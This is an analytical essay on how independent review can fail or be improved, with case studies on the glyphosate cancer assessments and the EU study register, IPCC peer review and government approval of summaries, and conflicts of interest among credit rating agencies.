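In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic". According to the campaign site GMWatch, IARC's 17 experts cited limited evidence of cancer in humans, sufficient evidence in laboratory animals, and evidence of damage to genetic material. That November, EFSA (2015) concluded that glyphosate was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans". In a fact sheet, EFSA (2015) added that all but one of the national experts thought neither the human nor the animal studies showed that glyphosate caused cancer.

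IARC and EFSA both reached conclusions about whether glyphosate is a cancer hazard, so their disagreement can't be explained, as it often is, by saying that IARC assesses hazard while EFSA assesses risk. *EU hazard classification of glyphosate* (Ryan and Rasenberg, 2023) defines a hazard as an intrinsic property of a substance, and risk as that hazard combined with exposure. The distinction matters to a shopper, because a chemical that can cause cancer at some dose may pose almost no risk as a trace on bread. ECHA, which looks only at hazard, declined to classify glyphosate as a carcinogen in 2017 and again in 2022.

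A better explanation is that the two bodies read different evidence. IARC considers only publicly available studies. EFSA also had the applicants' unpublished reports, so it had more data, but outside scientists couldn't check much of it.

IARC and EFSA also assessed somewhat different things. IARC included research on commercial products and the people who sprayed them, while EFSA concentrated on pure glyphosate. A co-formulant, one of the other ingredients in a product, could damage cells even if glyphosate did not, so both bodies could have been partly right. In 2016 the EU banned one co-formulant, POE-tallowamine, from glyphosate products.

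Even where IARC and the European assessors read the same rat and mouse studies, they weighed them differently. IARC gave more weight to whether tumours became more common as the dose rose. The European assessors relied more on comparing each dosed group with undosed animals, and on how often such tumours had appeared in undosed animals in the past. Publishing the data lets others see such a disagreement but doesn't settle it.

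### Attacks on both verdicts

Germany drafted the European assessment that EFSA reviewed in 2015, and its Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) wrote the sections on health. Members of the European Parliament commissioned an analysis from Stefan Weber, a plagiarism specialist, and Helmut Burtscher, a biochemist at an environmental group. Weber and Burtscher reported in January 2019 that about half the text in the chapters on published health studies came from the applicants' dossier without attribution. BfR replied that assessors customarily keep an applicant's wording when they agree with it.

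That defence is fair for a description of how a laboratory fed its rats, but much weaker for an evaluation. Some of the copied passages gave the applicants' reasons for discounting independent research. German officials may have checked every one of those judgements and agreed with it, but readers couldn't tell. BfR could have told them just by marking the borrowed text.

Monsanto had also influenced the scientific literature. In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review that concluded Roundup posed no health risk to people. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) quotes an internal email, released in a 2017 lawsuit, in which a Monsanto employee suggested saving money on a new paper by having the company write it. The employee wrote that outside scientists "would just edit & sign their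 names so to speak", and that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review the same way.

The journal retracted the review in November 2025, after other papers had cited it 614 times. Alexander Kaurov and the historian Naomi Oreskes had requested the retraction that July, and the editor, Martin van den Berg, said he had received no direct complaint before then. He objected to Monsanto's apparent hidden authorship and to the review's reliance on the company's unpublished studies when others existed. According to Nestle (2026), his notice also gave as a reason that the authors may have received undisclosed payments from Monsanto. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, says the review's acknowledgments properly described the company's role.

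In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues call the retraction censorship because the editor identified no scientific error. Ten of the 66 signatories declared interests related to glyphosate. The signatories argue that the review left out some studies only because competitors owned them and Monsanto could not share them. That may clear the review's three authors of deliberate omission, but it also means that a much-cited safety review depended on what one manufacturer could show them. The signatories also cite a 2016 review by Williams and others as independent support, though its journal corrected it in 2018. Retraction Watch reports that three of Williams's glyphosate papers needed corrections that year because the authors had not fully disclosed their ties to Monsanto.

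The ghost-writing probably had little effect on EFSA's conclusion. As Borgert and colleagues note, EFSA said in 2017 that the ghost-writing would not have changed its assessment, and regulators generally work from the original studies. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency has said its new assessment will not rely on the retracted article. The harm to public confidence was greater, because people who learn that a company secretly wrote one reassuring paper have reason to wonder about the others.

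IARC also faced suspicion over a conflict of interest. Within weeks of its glyphosate verdict, Christopher Portier, an American statistician who had advised the meeting but did not vote, signed a contract with a law firm representing cancer patients. He later testified that this work had earned him about $160,000. This doesn't show that he expected the money when he gave his advice, and 17 other people made the decision. But a rule barring advisers from such work for a year or two after a meeting would have spared IARC the suspicion.

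The more substantial criticism concerns data that IARC did not consider. Reuters reported in 2017 that Aaron Blair, who chaired the meeting, was an investigator on a large study of American pesticide users and knew of its unpublished results. They showed no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer at the centre of the human evidence. Blair said under oath that they would have made a "probable" classification less likely. IARC's rules excluded the results because they were unpublished. When the researchers later published a paper covering more than 54,000 people, they found no overall association with that cancer. IARC's rule kept out evidence that readers could not check, including some of the best evidence available. EFSA's practice had the opposite fault, since it allowed evidence that readers could not check. Publishing the studies before the assessment would reduce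 both problems.

### The court rulings of 2019

In 2014 Anthony Tweedale, a Brussels resident, asked EFSA for two studies it had used to set the acceptable daily intake of glyphosate. Four members of the European Parliament later asked for the methods and results of 12 unpublished cancer studies (Burchi (2019), in *European Court Annuls Prior Judgments to Protect Testing Information Related to Glyphosate*). EFSA withheld much of this, saying that disclosure could harm the companies' commercial interests.

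The EU General Court annulled both refusals on 7 March 2019. EU law presumes an overriding public interest in disclosing information about emissions into the environment, so the companies' commercial interests could not outweigh it. The court explained in a press release that this information covers both how much of a chemical is released and how it could affect the environment (EU General Court, 2019). EFSA welcomed the guidance, according to FeedNavigator's *EU court overturns EFSA decision to withhold unpublished studies* (2019).

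Tweedale won almost five years after his request. By then, EFSA had finished its assessment and the EU had renewed glyphosate's approval. A right to request documents is of limited use if the answer comes after the decision.

### A register of studies

The EU was already changing the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019) cites a petition to ban glyphosate, signed by more than a million people, as evidence of concern about secret industry studies. Applicants still commission and pay for the tests, but since the regulation took effect on 27 March 2021, they have had to tell EFSA the title, scope, laboratory and planned dates of each study they order to support an application. Laboratories in the EU must separately report the same studies, so EFSA can compare the two lists with what the company eventually submits.

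Suppose a hazardous product has a 10% probability of passing any one safety test by chance. The probability that it fails all ten of ten independent tests is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so a company that ran ten tests and submitted only the best could show a pass about 65% of the time.

The pass would mean much less than it appeared to. Suppose a harmless product passes each test with probability 0.9, a hazardous one passes with probability 0.1, and the regulator initially considers the two equally likely. After one pass in a single test, the probability that the product is hazardous falls to 10%. If the pass is the best of ten results, the probability falls only to about 39%, but a regulator who doesn't know about the other tests will still believe it is 10%. A regulator who sees one pass and nine failures can be almost certain that the product is hazardous.

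Companies are unlikely to repeat a two-year rat study ten times, so the danger is probably greater with cheaper tests, or with the choice of how to analyse a single study. The register does little about that choice, because it records a study's title and scope but not the planned analysis. The same arithmetic can also create false alarms. If researchers compare 20 kinds of tumour, and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false positive, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent effect from a harmless chemical.

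A company that breaks the rules faces a delay, which is a serious penalty when it is waiting to sell a product. Its application is invalid if it relies on a study the company did not register or omits one it did, unless the company has a valid justification. The company can correct the problem and reapply, but the assessment then starts only six months later. If EFSA discovers during its assessment that data are missing, it pauses the assessment until six months after the company supplies them.

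A company could still hide a bad result by never registering the study, especially if it used a laboratory outside the EU. Those laboratories have to report studies only if an agreement with their country requires it, so EFSA may have no laboratory reports to compare with the company's. The register also stays closed to the public until the company applies for approval, so outsiders may never learn about poor results if the company abandons the product.

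### Publication and public testing

Once EFSA accepts an application as valid, it must publish the supporting studies without delay, so that other scientists can examine them during the assessment. A company can ask EFSA to keep a few kinds of information secret, such as its manufacturing process or its market share, if it shows that disclosure could significantly harm it. It can't keep secret any manufacturing details that matter for judging safety. Competitors may read the studies but can't use them to win approval for their own products, which addresses much of the commercial objection EFSA had raised in court.

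EFSA must also ask the public whether other relevant data exist. Before a renewal, it must consult on the design of the studies a company plans to run, so a critic who thinks a test uses the wrong dose can object before the company spends two years on it.

In exceptional cases of serious controversy or conflicting results, the Commission can ask EFSA to commission a verification study at public expense. This is the only part of the reform that takes the choice of laboratory and design away from the applicant. But EFSA can't commission such a study on its own initiative, and a study that takes years may finish too late to inform the decision that prompted it.

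### Waiting periods for experts

The regulation also makes it hard for one politician to fill EFSA's scientific panels, whereas an American health secretary can appoint a vaccine committee alone. EFSA's executive director lists at least twice as many suitable candidates as there are places, and a management board chooses panel members from that list for five-year terms. The board has a member from every EU country, plus members from the Commission, the European Parliament, industry and civil society.

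A policy EFSA adopted in 2017 requires scientists who have worked for or advised a company on matters within a panel's remit to wait two years before joining that panel. Private sources may supply no more than a quarter of a panellist's research budget in the panel's field. The European Parliament had wanted a broader ban covering ties to any company whose products EFSA assesses. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, calculated in 2017 that 46% of panel experts had a financial conflict of interest by its own, stricter standard.

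A broader ban would also make it harder to find experts, and fewer people were already applying, according to the 2019 regulation. A waiting period before someone joins a panel would not prevent a case like Portier's, where the paid work began afterwards.

These rules had little bearing on glyphosate. EFSA staff and employees of national authorities peer-review pesticides, so no panel of outside scientists wrote the conclusion. EFSA checks and publishes the national experts' declarations of interest, but national governments choose the experts.

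### The 2023 renewal and later reviews

The next review of glyphosate was much more open than the one in 2015. France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden shared the drafting, so the assessment no longer depended on one national agency. The public consultation drew 416 submissions. EFSA published the comments and the experts' responses, along with a final assessment report of about 11,000 pages, more than twice the usual length. When HEAL, a health campaign, objected to the decision not to classify glyphosate as a carcinogen, ECHA (2022) replied in writing. In July 2023 EFSA reported no critical areas of concern, though it listed data gaps.

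National governments still could not agree on renewal. Neither side won a large enough majority in two votes that autumn, so the Commission renewed the approval itself, until December 2033. In 2015 all but one of the national experts had agreed on glyphosate's cancer risk, yet only 18 of the 28 governments voted for the previous renewal in 2017. Ministers were also weighing farming, wildlife and public opinion, so a divided vote doesn't prove that they distrusted EFSA's science.

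The companies filed their dossier in June 2020, nine months before the new law took effect, so they did not have to register their studies in advance. They did put the files on their own website. The 2023 renewal is therefore evidence about openness in general, but it provides almost no evidence about the register.

The openness did not reassure opponents. In June 2025 the Ramazzini Institute, an independent Italian laboratory, published a study reporting that rats exposed to glyphosate from before birth developed leukaemia and other cancers, some at doses European regulators consider safe. PAN Europe, a campaign group, said the authorities had ignored early warnings of these results during the 2023 renewal. BfR replied that the study did not refute the many existing ones, and that nobody could analyse it properly until the institute released the raw data. A verification study might have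 suited this dispute. The Commission asked ECHA and EFSA to evaluate the Ramazzini study, and promised to amend or withdraw the approval if they found that glyphosate no longer met the criteria (EHN's *Glyphosate safety faces renewed scrutiny after rat cancer study*).

The regulators were now asking the institute, a critic of glyphosate, for unpublished data. It provided its raw data by October 2025, and EFSA's *1st Working Group meeting on Global Glyphosate Study* (2026) records that the two agencies then questioned it closely. The institute confirmed that its pathologists had known which rats received glyphosate, and cited American guidance that recommends this over blind examination. It had diagnosed leukaemia from the appearance of tissue alone, without blood tests. It also asked EFSA to keep its historical tumour data confidential, because some of them were unpublished, and EFSA removed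 parts of the published answers at the institute's request. Independent researchers have reasons to protect unpublished work, but readers face the same difficulty in checking their conclusions as they did in checking Monsanto's.

ECHA's risk assessment committee decided on 8 September 2026 that the study did not change its view of glyphosate. Henderson reports in *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data* that the full explanation was due "within a few months". Announcing the verdict so far ahead of the reasons was a mistake, because critics could reject it at once, but outsiders could not yet check whether the committee had answered the study's findings.

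Public funding doesn't settle such arguments either, because a government with a strong view can make people doubt the research it pays for, much as a manufacturer can. In November 2026 researchers at the US National Institutes of Health released three analyses that linked glyphosate to cancer, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026). Health Nerd's *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer* (2026) objected that the analyses contained no new data and gave little support for a link. It also pointed out that Kennedy, whose department includes the institutes, had spent years arguing that glyphosate was dangerous.

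There is little direct evidence that the European reform has raised public trust, and campaigners who opposed glyphosate in 2015 still oppose it. But the quality of the argument has improved, because critics can now point to particular weaknesses and regulators have to answer them. Tweedale had to sue to read two studies, whereas anyone can now read the agencies' questions about how a laboratory housed its rats and diagnosed their tumours.

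The register will get its first real test on glyphosate when companies prepare for the renewal due by 2033. Britain, which has left the EU, is deciding sooner. Its Health and Safety Executive opened a 60-day consultation on its draft assessment on 3 December 2026, and extended the current approval to 29 December 2027 to allow time for the review (HSE's *Public consultation opens on the renewal assessment of glyphosate in Great Britain* (2026)).

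## Peer review and government approval at the climate panel

During its latest review of glyphosate, EFSA published the comments it received along with the experts' replies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does this on a much larger scale, and then asks governments to agree on every line of its summary. Two United Nations bodies set up the panel in 1988 to assess research on climate change, and it now has 195 member states. The panel cannot approve or ban anything, so its history shows how peer review works under political pressure, but not how it would work if a finding could keep a product off the market.

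### How the panel produces a report

Volunteer scientists write the reports in three working groups. The first covers the physical science, the second the effects of climate change and how people can adapt, and the third ways to cut emissions. After governments agree on an outline, they and accredited observer organisations nominate authors. The scientists whom governments have elected to lead each working group then choose the authors, and may add people nobody nominated. Under procedures last amended by the IPCC (2013), they should aim for a range of views and regions, a balance of men and women, and a mix of newcomers and veterans.

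Outside experts comment on the first draft. Experts and governments comment on the second, which comes with a draft Summary for Policymakers. The authors must reply in writing to every comment on these two drafts. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who took no part in writing it. They check that the authors have considered the comments and described genuine controversies, but the authors have the last word on the text. Once the report is out, the panel publishes the drafts, the comments and the replies. The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 comments on its Sixth Assessment Report, 78,007 of them on the volume about physical science.

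Finally, government delegates meet the authors and go through the summary line by line. They "accept" the chapters as a whole, without debating the wording.

### The glaciers that were to vanish by 2035

According to the chapter on Asia in the panel's 2007 report, the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. According to the next sentence, they would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The two predictions contradict each other, and the Himalayas have only about 33,000 square kilometres of glacier. Georg Kaser, an Austrian glaciologist, said the region would have to warm by 18°C, and stay that warm, for its highest glaciers to melt.

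The chapter cited a 2005 report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 article in *New Scientist*. Banerjee and Collins (2010), in *Drilling Down*, found a much closer match in the April 1999 issue of *Down to Earth*, an Indian environmental magazine. The wording is almost identical, and so is a table that wrongly gives one glacier's retreat as 135 metres a year because someone divided 2,840 metres by 21 years instead of 121. The WWF report gives the correct figure, 23 metres, so the chapter's authors almost certainly took the table from the magazine. The magazine had garbled a Russian paper, which gave the date as 2350 and covered all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions.

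The magazine attributed the other prediction to a report by the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain, but the report contains no such prediction. According to The Christian Science Monitor, Hasnain later said he had noticed the misreporting ten years earlier but had not asked for a correction, because the article was not in a scientific journal.

The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review by an organisation of national science academies, used the published reviewer comments to trace how the error got through review. Six experts reviewed the section in the first draft, and none criticised it. The second draft drew 12 comments from experts and four from governments. The table combines the council's account with that of Banerjee and Collins.

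| Who commented | Objection | Authors' reply | Effect on the chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Saltz, Ben-Gurion University | The glaciers could not both vanish and shrink to 100,000 square kilometres | "Missed to clarify this one" | None |
| Hayley Fowler, Newcastle University | Some large glaciers in the western Himalayas seemed to be growing | They could not get hold of the papers she suggested | None |
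| A member of the panel's support staff | The section had only one reference | "More references added" | Two new references, one of them the WWF report |
| Government of Japan | Questioned how probable the melting was | "Appropriate revisions and edits made" | "Likely" added to one sentence, "very high" left in the other |

The WWF reference was in neither draft that reviewers saw (RealClimate 2010), so they could not have checked it. The authors' trouble with Fowler's papers is also a poor excuse, because other authors in the same working group cited at least one of them. The InterAcademy Council blamed the authors for not considering good comments carefully, and the review editors for allowing this.

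India's government called the draft summary's conclusion about the glaciers "very drastic" and wanted it either supported with a reference or deleted. The published summary left out the claim, though the chapter kept it. India's comment may not have been the reason for the omission, because the authors shortened all the regional passages at that stage.

Expert attention was also uneven. The first draft of the Asia chapter drew 882 expert comments, compared with 1,329 for North America and 1,376 for Australia and New Zealand. Kaser, who worked on the volume about physical science, thought any of that volume's many glaciologists would have caught the mistake if they had read the Asia chapter carefully. But he also says he warned the panel about the paragraph in 2006, before publication, so finding the error was not enough to get it corrected.

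The mistake did not become widely known for nearly three years. In November 2009 a discussion among scientists about a new study led Graham Cogley, a Canadian geographer, to look up the chapter's sources. Hood (2010) reported on 18 January that the panel would investigate. Two days later the panel conceded that the estimates were "poorly substantiated" and that it had not properly applied its own standards of evidence, according to MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010).

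The published comments did not prevent the error, but they let outsiders work out which objections the authors had received and ignored. Few expert panels leave such a useful record of their own failure. No company stood to lose sales over the paragraph. If it had blocked a company's product, the error might have been corrected sooner, because that company would have had a strong reason to trace the source at once.

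### What the 2010 review recommended

The UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, and the panel's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council for a review in March 2010. The council found the assessment process successful overall but criticised much of how the panel worked. It also noted that a Dutch government agency had found the 2007 report's key findings unaffected by its errors.

Review editors did not always make authors explain why they had rejected a comment. The leaders of each working group were responsible for its report and also picked its review editors, so the review was not truly independent. The council saw no obvious outside body that could take over such a large job.

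The three working groups also expressed uncertainty in different ways. The first mostly used a scale of likelihood, in which "very likely" means a probability above 90%. The second mostly used a scale of confidence, in which "high confidence" means about an 8 in 10 chance of being right. The third described only how much evidence there was and how much experts agreed. The council found that the second group had expressed high confidence in some statements that had little evidence behind them and in others too vague to refute. A forecast that climate change will affect farming somewhere, for instance, is almost certain to be right but is too vague to help a farmer. The council wanted all three groups to describe the evidence and the agreement, and to give numerical probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence.

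The panel's management was too slow to deal with a public controversy. Governments made the major decisions at an annual meeting, and a secretariat of ten people did the daily work. The panel also had no conflict-of-interest policy for its chairman or authors. Critics had questioned Pachauri's work as an adviser to energy companies and a member of their boards, but the council did not investigate this.

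The panel adopted many of the recommendations. It created an executive committee, though without the outside members the council had wanted, and adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011. Its procedures now include criteria for choosing authors. Under these procedures, newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information, and authors should base their statements of certainty mainly on the strength of the evidence and the level of agreement.

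Since May 2011, the panel has had a formal procedure that critics can use to seek corrections. If the authors deny the mistake, the deadlines for two successive groups of reviewers add up to eight months. Before this procedure existed, the panel admitted the glacier error about two months after Cogley began looking into it.

Two of the rejected recommendations are directly relevant to the glacier case. The council wanted reports to flag sources that had not been peer reviewed, but the current rules put every source in the same reference list. It also wanted authors to concentrate on the most serious objections and reply briefly to the rest, because the 90,000 comments on the 2007 report had already stretched their ability to respond thoughtfully. Authors still have to answer every comment, and there are now more than twice as many. Requiring a reply to every comment stops authors from quietly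 skipping a criticism, but it also makes perfunctory answers like the ones about the glaciers more likely.

### Line-by-line approval

Respondents to the InterAcademy Council's questionnaire raised more concerns about government approval of the summary than about any other part of the process. The approval meetings last several days and commonly end with an all-night session, which gives an advantage to large delegations and to delegates with stamina. Authors can reject a change that contradicts their chapters, but some of them work for the governments whose delegates are asking for the change.

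Governments made some of their best-known cuts in Berlin in April 2014, to the summary of the volume on reducing emissions. Delegates removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, after some developing countries objected to the categories. David Victor, one of the volume's authors, and two colleagues described the deletions in *Science*. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, wrote that delegates had cut almost three-quarters of the text on that subject, taking out whatever made any one government uncomfortable. Governments can also narrow a report before anyone writes it, when they negotiate the outline. Oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed any mention of fossil fuels at that stage.

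Political approval does not always make a summary milder. The Dutch agency found that the 2007 summary on the effects of climate change emphasized the harms more than the chapters did, and governments had agreed to that approach.

The IPCC (2024) argues that the line-by-line discussion makes the summary clearer and that the authors' presence keeps it scientifically sound. The process can also be defended on political grounds, because a government that has agreed to every sentence can't easily dismiss the summary later as the work of activists. The remaining sentences are ones that both oil exporters and low-lying islands were willing to accept, which gives negotiators a common set of facts.

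Defenders add that approval leaves the chapters intact, which is nearly true. The income figures cut in Berlin remained in the longer report. But the rules allow authors to change a chapter after the meeting to match the approved summary, when one would expect the summary to follow the chapter. The authors must list such changes in writing, so readers can at least see them.

Approval therefore seems tolerable mainly because the panel also publishes the chapters. A reader who suspects that governments have softened the summary can compare it with them. But most policymakers will read only the summary, so they won't know what is missing. The council suggested that delegates approve the summary one section at a time, which would be quicker and leave less room for interference, but the panel kept line-by-line approval.

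### The American withdrawal and the dispute over dates

A government's approval does not bind its successors. The United States approved the summaries of the Sixth Assessment Report under President Biden. On 7 January 2026 President Trump announced that the country would leave the panel and 65 other international organisations, which his administration called "wasteful, ineffective, and harmful", according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026). Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the decision explains that, for UN bodies, the White House memorandum defined withdrawal as ending participation or funding.

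In practice the United States had left almost a year earlier. E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change* reports that in February 2025 the administration kept its delegation away from a meeting in China about the next assessment. The administration also stopped paying into the panel's budget and nominated no authors. The delegation would have included Katherine Calvin, a federal scientist elected to help lead the working group on cutting emissions. Her role made the withdrawal more expensive for the panel, because a working group's support staff is normally funded by the home country of one of its leaders.

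American scientists can still write for the panel, since observer organisations may nominate authors. A group of universities hosted by the American Geophysical Union now handles the nominations, according to AGU's *Call for Experts for Upcoming IPCC Work*. The withdrawal has therefore deprived the panel of American money and official support, but not necessarily of American expertise. If the United States stays away from the next approval meetings, it will give up its chance to change the summaries.

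The governments that remain can't agree on when the next reports should appear. Basu (2026) describes the two sides in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three volumes by 2028, in time for a formal review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya are among those resisting that deadline. They say more time would protect the quality of the science and let more countries take part.

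Participation is a real problem. A negotiator from Chad quoted in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) said that fewer than ten African countries managed to join the panel's online meeting in December 2026. But delay also suits any government that would rather negotiate without the findings. A report that arrives after the 2028 review will be much less useful to that review, even if its text is unchanged.

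By then countries had failed six times in nearly three years to agree on the timetable, and they were also arguing over the budget, with some governments objecting to spending plans that seemed to favour one schedule over the other. Without an agreed budget for 2027, the secretariat could not have paid for author meetings, even with money it already had. The governments agreed on a partial budget, which the panel's chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise", and postponed the decision on the timetable until their next in-person meeting.

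## Credit rating agencies and the pollution-audit experiment in Gujarat

The climate panel's authors are volunteers, and no company pays for a chapter. Credit rating agencies earn most of their income from the companies whose debts they judge, and before 2008 American financial rules gave their opinions great regulatory weight. Their failure in the financial crisis is a case of paid inspection going wrong, but it can't show how much the payment was to blame, because the agencies also had poor data and models. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) comes closer to answering that question. It reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat in which some pollution auditors no longer depended on the factories they audited.

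### How a rating came to decide who could buy

A credit rating predicts how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Ratings run from AAA down to D, which means the debt is already in default. Ratings of BBB and above are called "investment grade", and lower ones are called "junk". Senator Carl Levin chaired the main congressional inquiry into the rating agencies. His *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010) gives the historical expected loss as below 0.05% for AAA investments and below 1% for BBB.

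American regulators wrote these grades into their rules. A bank's required capital depended partly on the ratings of its investments, and some pension funds, insurers and savings institutions could not hold anything below investment grade. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) decided which agencies' ratings counted. Three of those agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, had more than 90% of the market. A poor rating removed many of a bond's possible buyers, though it was still legal to sell the bond.

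Investors originally paid for ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies switched to charging issuers, the organisations that sell the bonds. One explanation, repeated by Becker and Milbourn (2011) in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, is that cheap photocopying had made it too easy for investors to share ratings without paying. By 2008 S&P was charging most corporate issuers up to 0.0425% of the sum they borrowed, with a minimum of $67,500.

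The issuer also chose the agency, whereas a drug company that pays the FDA's fees has no choice of regulator.

### Rating shopping and the mortgage securities

In the years before the crisis, the agencies' fastest-growing business was rating securities that banks built from home loans. A bank pooled many mortgages and sold claims on the repayments in layers called tranches. The top tranche was paid first and was designed to earn a AAA rating. Banks then pooled lower tranches from many deals and divided the new pool in the same way, so some of the repackaged claims were also rated AAA. The three big agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex products like these.

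Rating shopping means taking a deal to several agencies and hiring the one that offers the best grade. It achieves little with ordinary corporate bonds, because Moody's and S&P can work from published accounts and rate nearly all of those sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. But to rate a mortgage security, an agency needs data that only the bank has. As Becker and Milbourn point out, the bank can therefore avoid a harsh rating by withholding the data. This control over the data makes its threat to hire another agency effective.

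Some agency staff described the pressure in writing. One S&P analyst complained that a new version of a ratings model could have come out months earlier if staff had not had to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share". In 2007 a UBS banker would not cooperate with analysts rating one of the repackaged pools, and an S&P analyst told colleagues that such deals were unlikely to perform. S&P and Moody's rated the pool's top four tranches AAA that April and downgraded the pool six months later.

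By April 2010, according to Levin, the agencies had cut to junk 93% of the AAA securities that banks issued in 2006 and backed with subprime mortgages (loans to risky borrowers), and 91% of those from 2007. They had also cut to junk 97% of the two years' AAA securities backed by option ARMs, mortgages that let the borrower pay so little each month that the debt grew. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, counted 36,346 tranches of all kinds that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA.

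Because the rules depended on ratings, the downgrades themselves did damage, even though a downgrade is only a change of opinion and some of these securities may still have repaid most of what they owed. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the final report of the inquiry by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that the downgrades triggered sales of assets that had lost investment-grade status and helped cause the market for subprime securities to collapse.

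The agencies failed partly out of ignorance, because they had little data on how the new kinds of mortgage would perform and assumed too few defaults. But ignorance is a poor explanation for what S&P did in July 2006, when it adopted a model that demanded 40% more protection against losses for BBB subprime securities but did not retest the ones it had already rated. Moody's also strengthened its model without revisiting its old ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite further evidence that money mattered, from a comparison of how an agency paid by issuers and an agency paid by investors rated the same companies. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

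The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". According to Rusch, in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*, four of the commission's members dissented from the report.

### Whether more competition helped

When issuers choose the rating agency, agencies compete to please issuers, who want high ratings more than accurate ones. This undermines the case for more competition, which many policymakers thought was the remedy for the dominance of three agencies.

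Becker and Milbourn tested this using the growth of Fitch, which had long been much smaller than S&P and Moody's. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. As Fitch's share rose, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and those ratings became less closely related to the interest investors demanded.

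They also became worse at predicting default. If ratings are informative, companies rated junk should default far more often than those rated investment grade. Companies that S&P rated junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had simply grown in industries where default was harder to foresee. They tried to predict defaults from company accounts, and this worked no worse in the industries where Fitch was strong. The result is still contested. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the Fitch evidence against the opposing view that agencies won't sacrifice their reputations by inflating ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* found that S&P's and Moody's ratings of governments between 2000 and 2016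 were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a smaller rival, DBRS, did.

Becker and Milbourn's evidence covers only corporate bonds, and they cite two other cases in which competition seems to have helped. Ratings of insurance companies improved when S&P began competing with the single established agency, and competition among stock analysts also had good effects. Investors pay stock analysts indirectly, so the analysts compete to please people who want accurate forecasts. Competition is more dangerous when a company hires its own inspector.

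### The board that would have assigned raters

After the crisis, Congress tried to reduce the ratings' regulatory weight. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 required every federal agency to remove mandatory reliance on ratings from its regulations, as the SEC explained in a report on its own rules. If fewer rules depend on a AAA rating, issuers have less reason to press for one. But regulators then need another way to measure risk, and they had made little progress by May 2013, according to Carrier Management (2013).

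The SEC also tried to encourage second opinions by requiring that the data behind a paid rating be shared with other agencies, so that they could publish unpaid ratings of the same security. In a Senate speech, *Credit Rating Agencies*, Franken (2013) said the programme had produced only one or two ratings by the time the SEC reported on it. An agency that used the programme would have done expensive work without pay and, if its rating was harsh, annoyed a potential client.

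Senators Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican, had proposed a more direct remedy in a 2010 amendment. An independent board would choose which agency gave each mortgage security or similar product its first rating. Investors such as pension fund managers would hold most of the seats, alongside people from the agencies, banks and universities. The board would assign work based on each agency's capacity, expertise and, in time, record of accuracy. The Senate passed the amendment by a large majority, including 11 Republicans.

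The final act was weaker. Under the U.S. Code (2010), the SEC "shall" create an assignment system, but only after a study and only as it finds "necessary or appropriate". If it acts, it must use the Senate's design unless it decides another would be better. The study came out in December 2012, about five months late. According to the law firm Orrick, it compared the board with an improved data-sharing programme and with other ways of paying agencies, and recommended a public discussion of all three.

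At that discussion, in May 2013, the three big agencies opposed the board. S&P's president, Douglas Peterson, said it could create new conflicts of interest and be costly and slow to set up. Scott Garrett, a Republican congressman, objected that investors would take the government's choice of an agency as "a tacit endorsement" and rely on ratings even more. Joffe (2013), in *Mr. Ratings Reformer Goes to Washington*, left convinced that the idea was dead. He had worked at Moody's Analytics for more than a decade and did not support the board, but he regretted its end.

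He was right. The SEC never created the board, although the provision was still in the federal code in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings*. The words "necessary or appropriate" allowed the SEC to keep studying the proposal, so it never had to reject it.

Garrett's objection was the most serious, though the government had already endorsed ratings by writing them into its rules. A board run by investors might also have been less neutral than Franken hoped, because many investors welcomed generous ratings before the crisis. A AAA mortgage security paid more than other AAA investments and still satisfied the rules.

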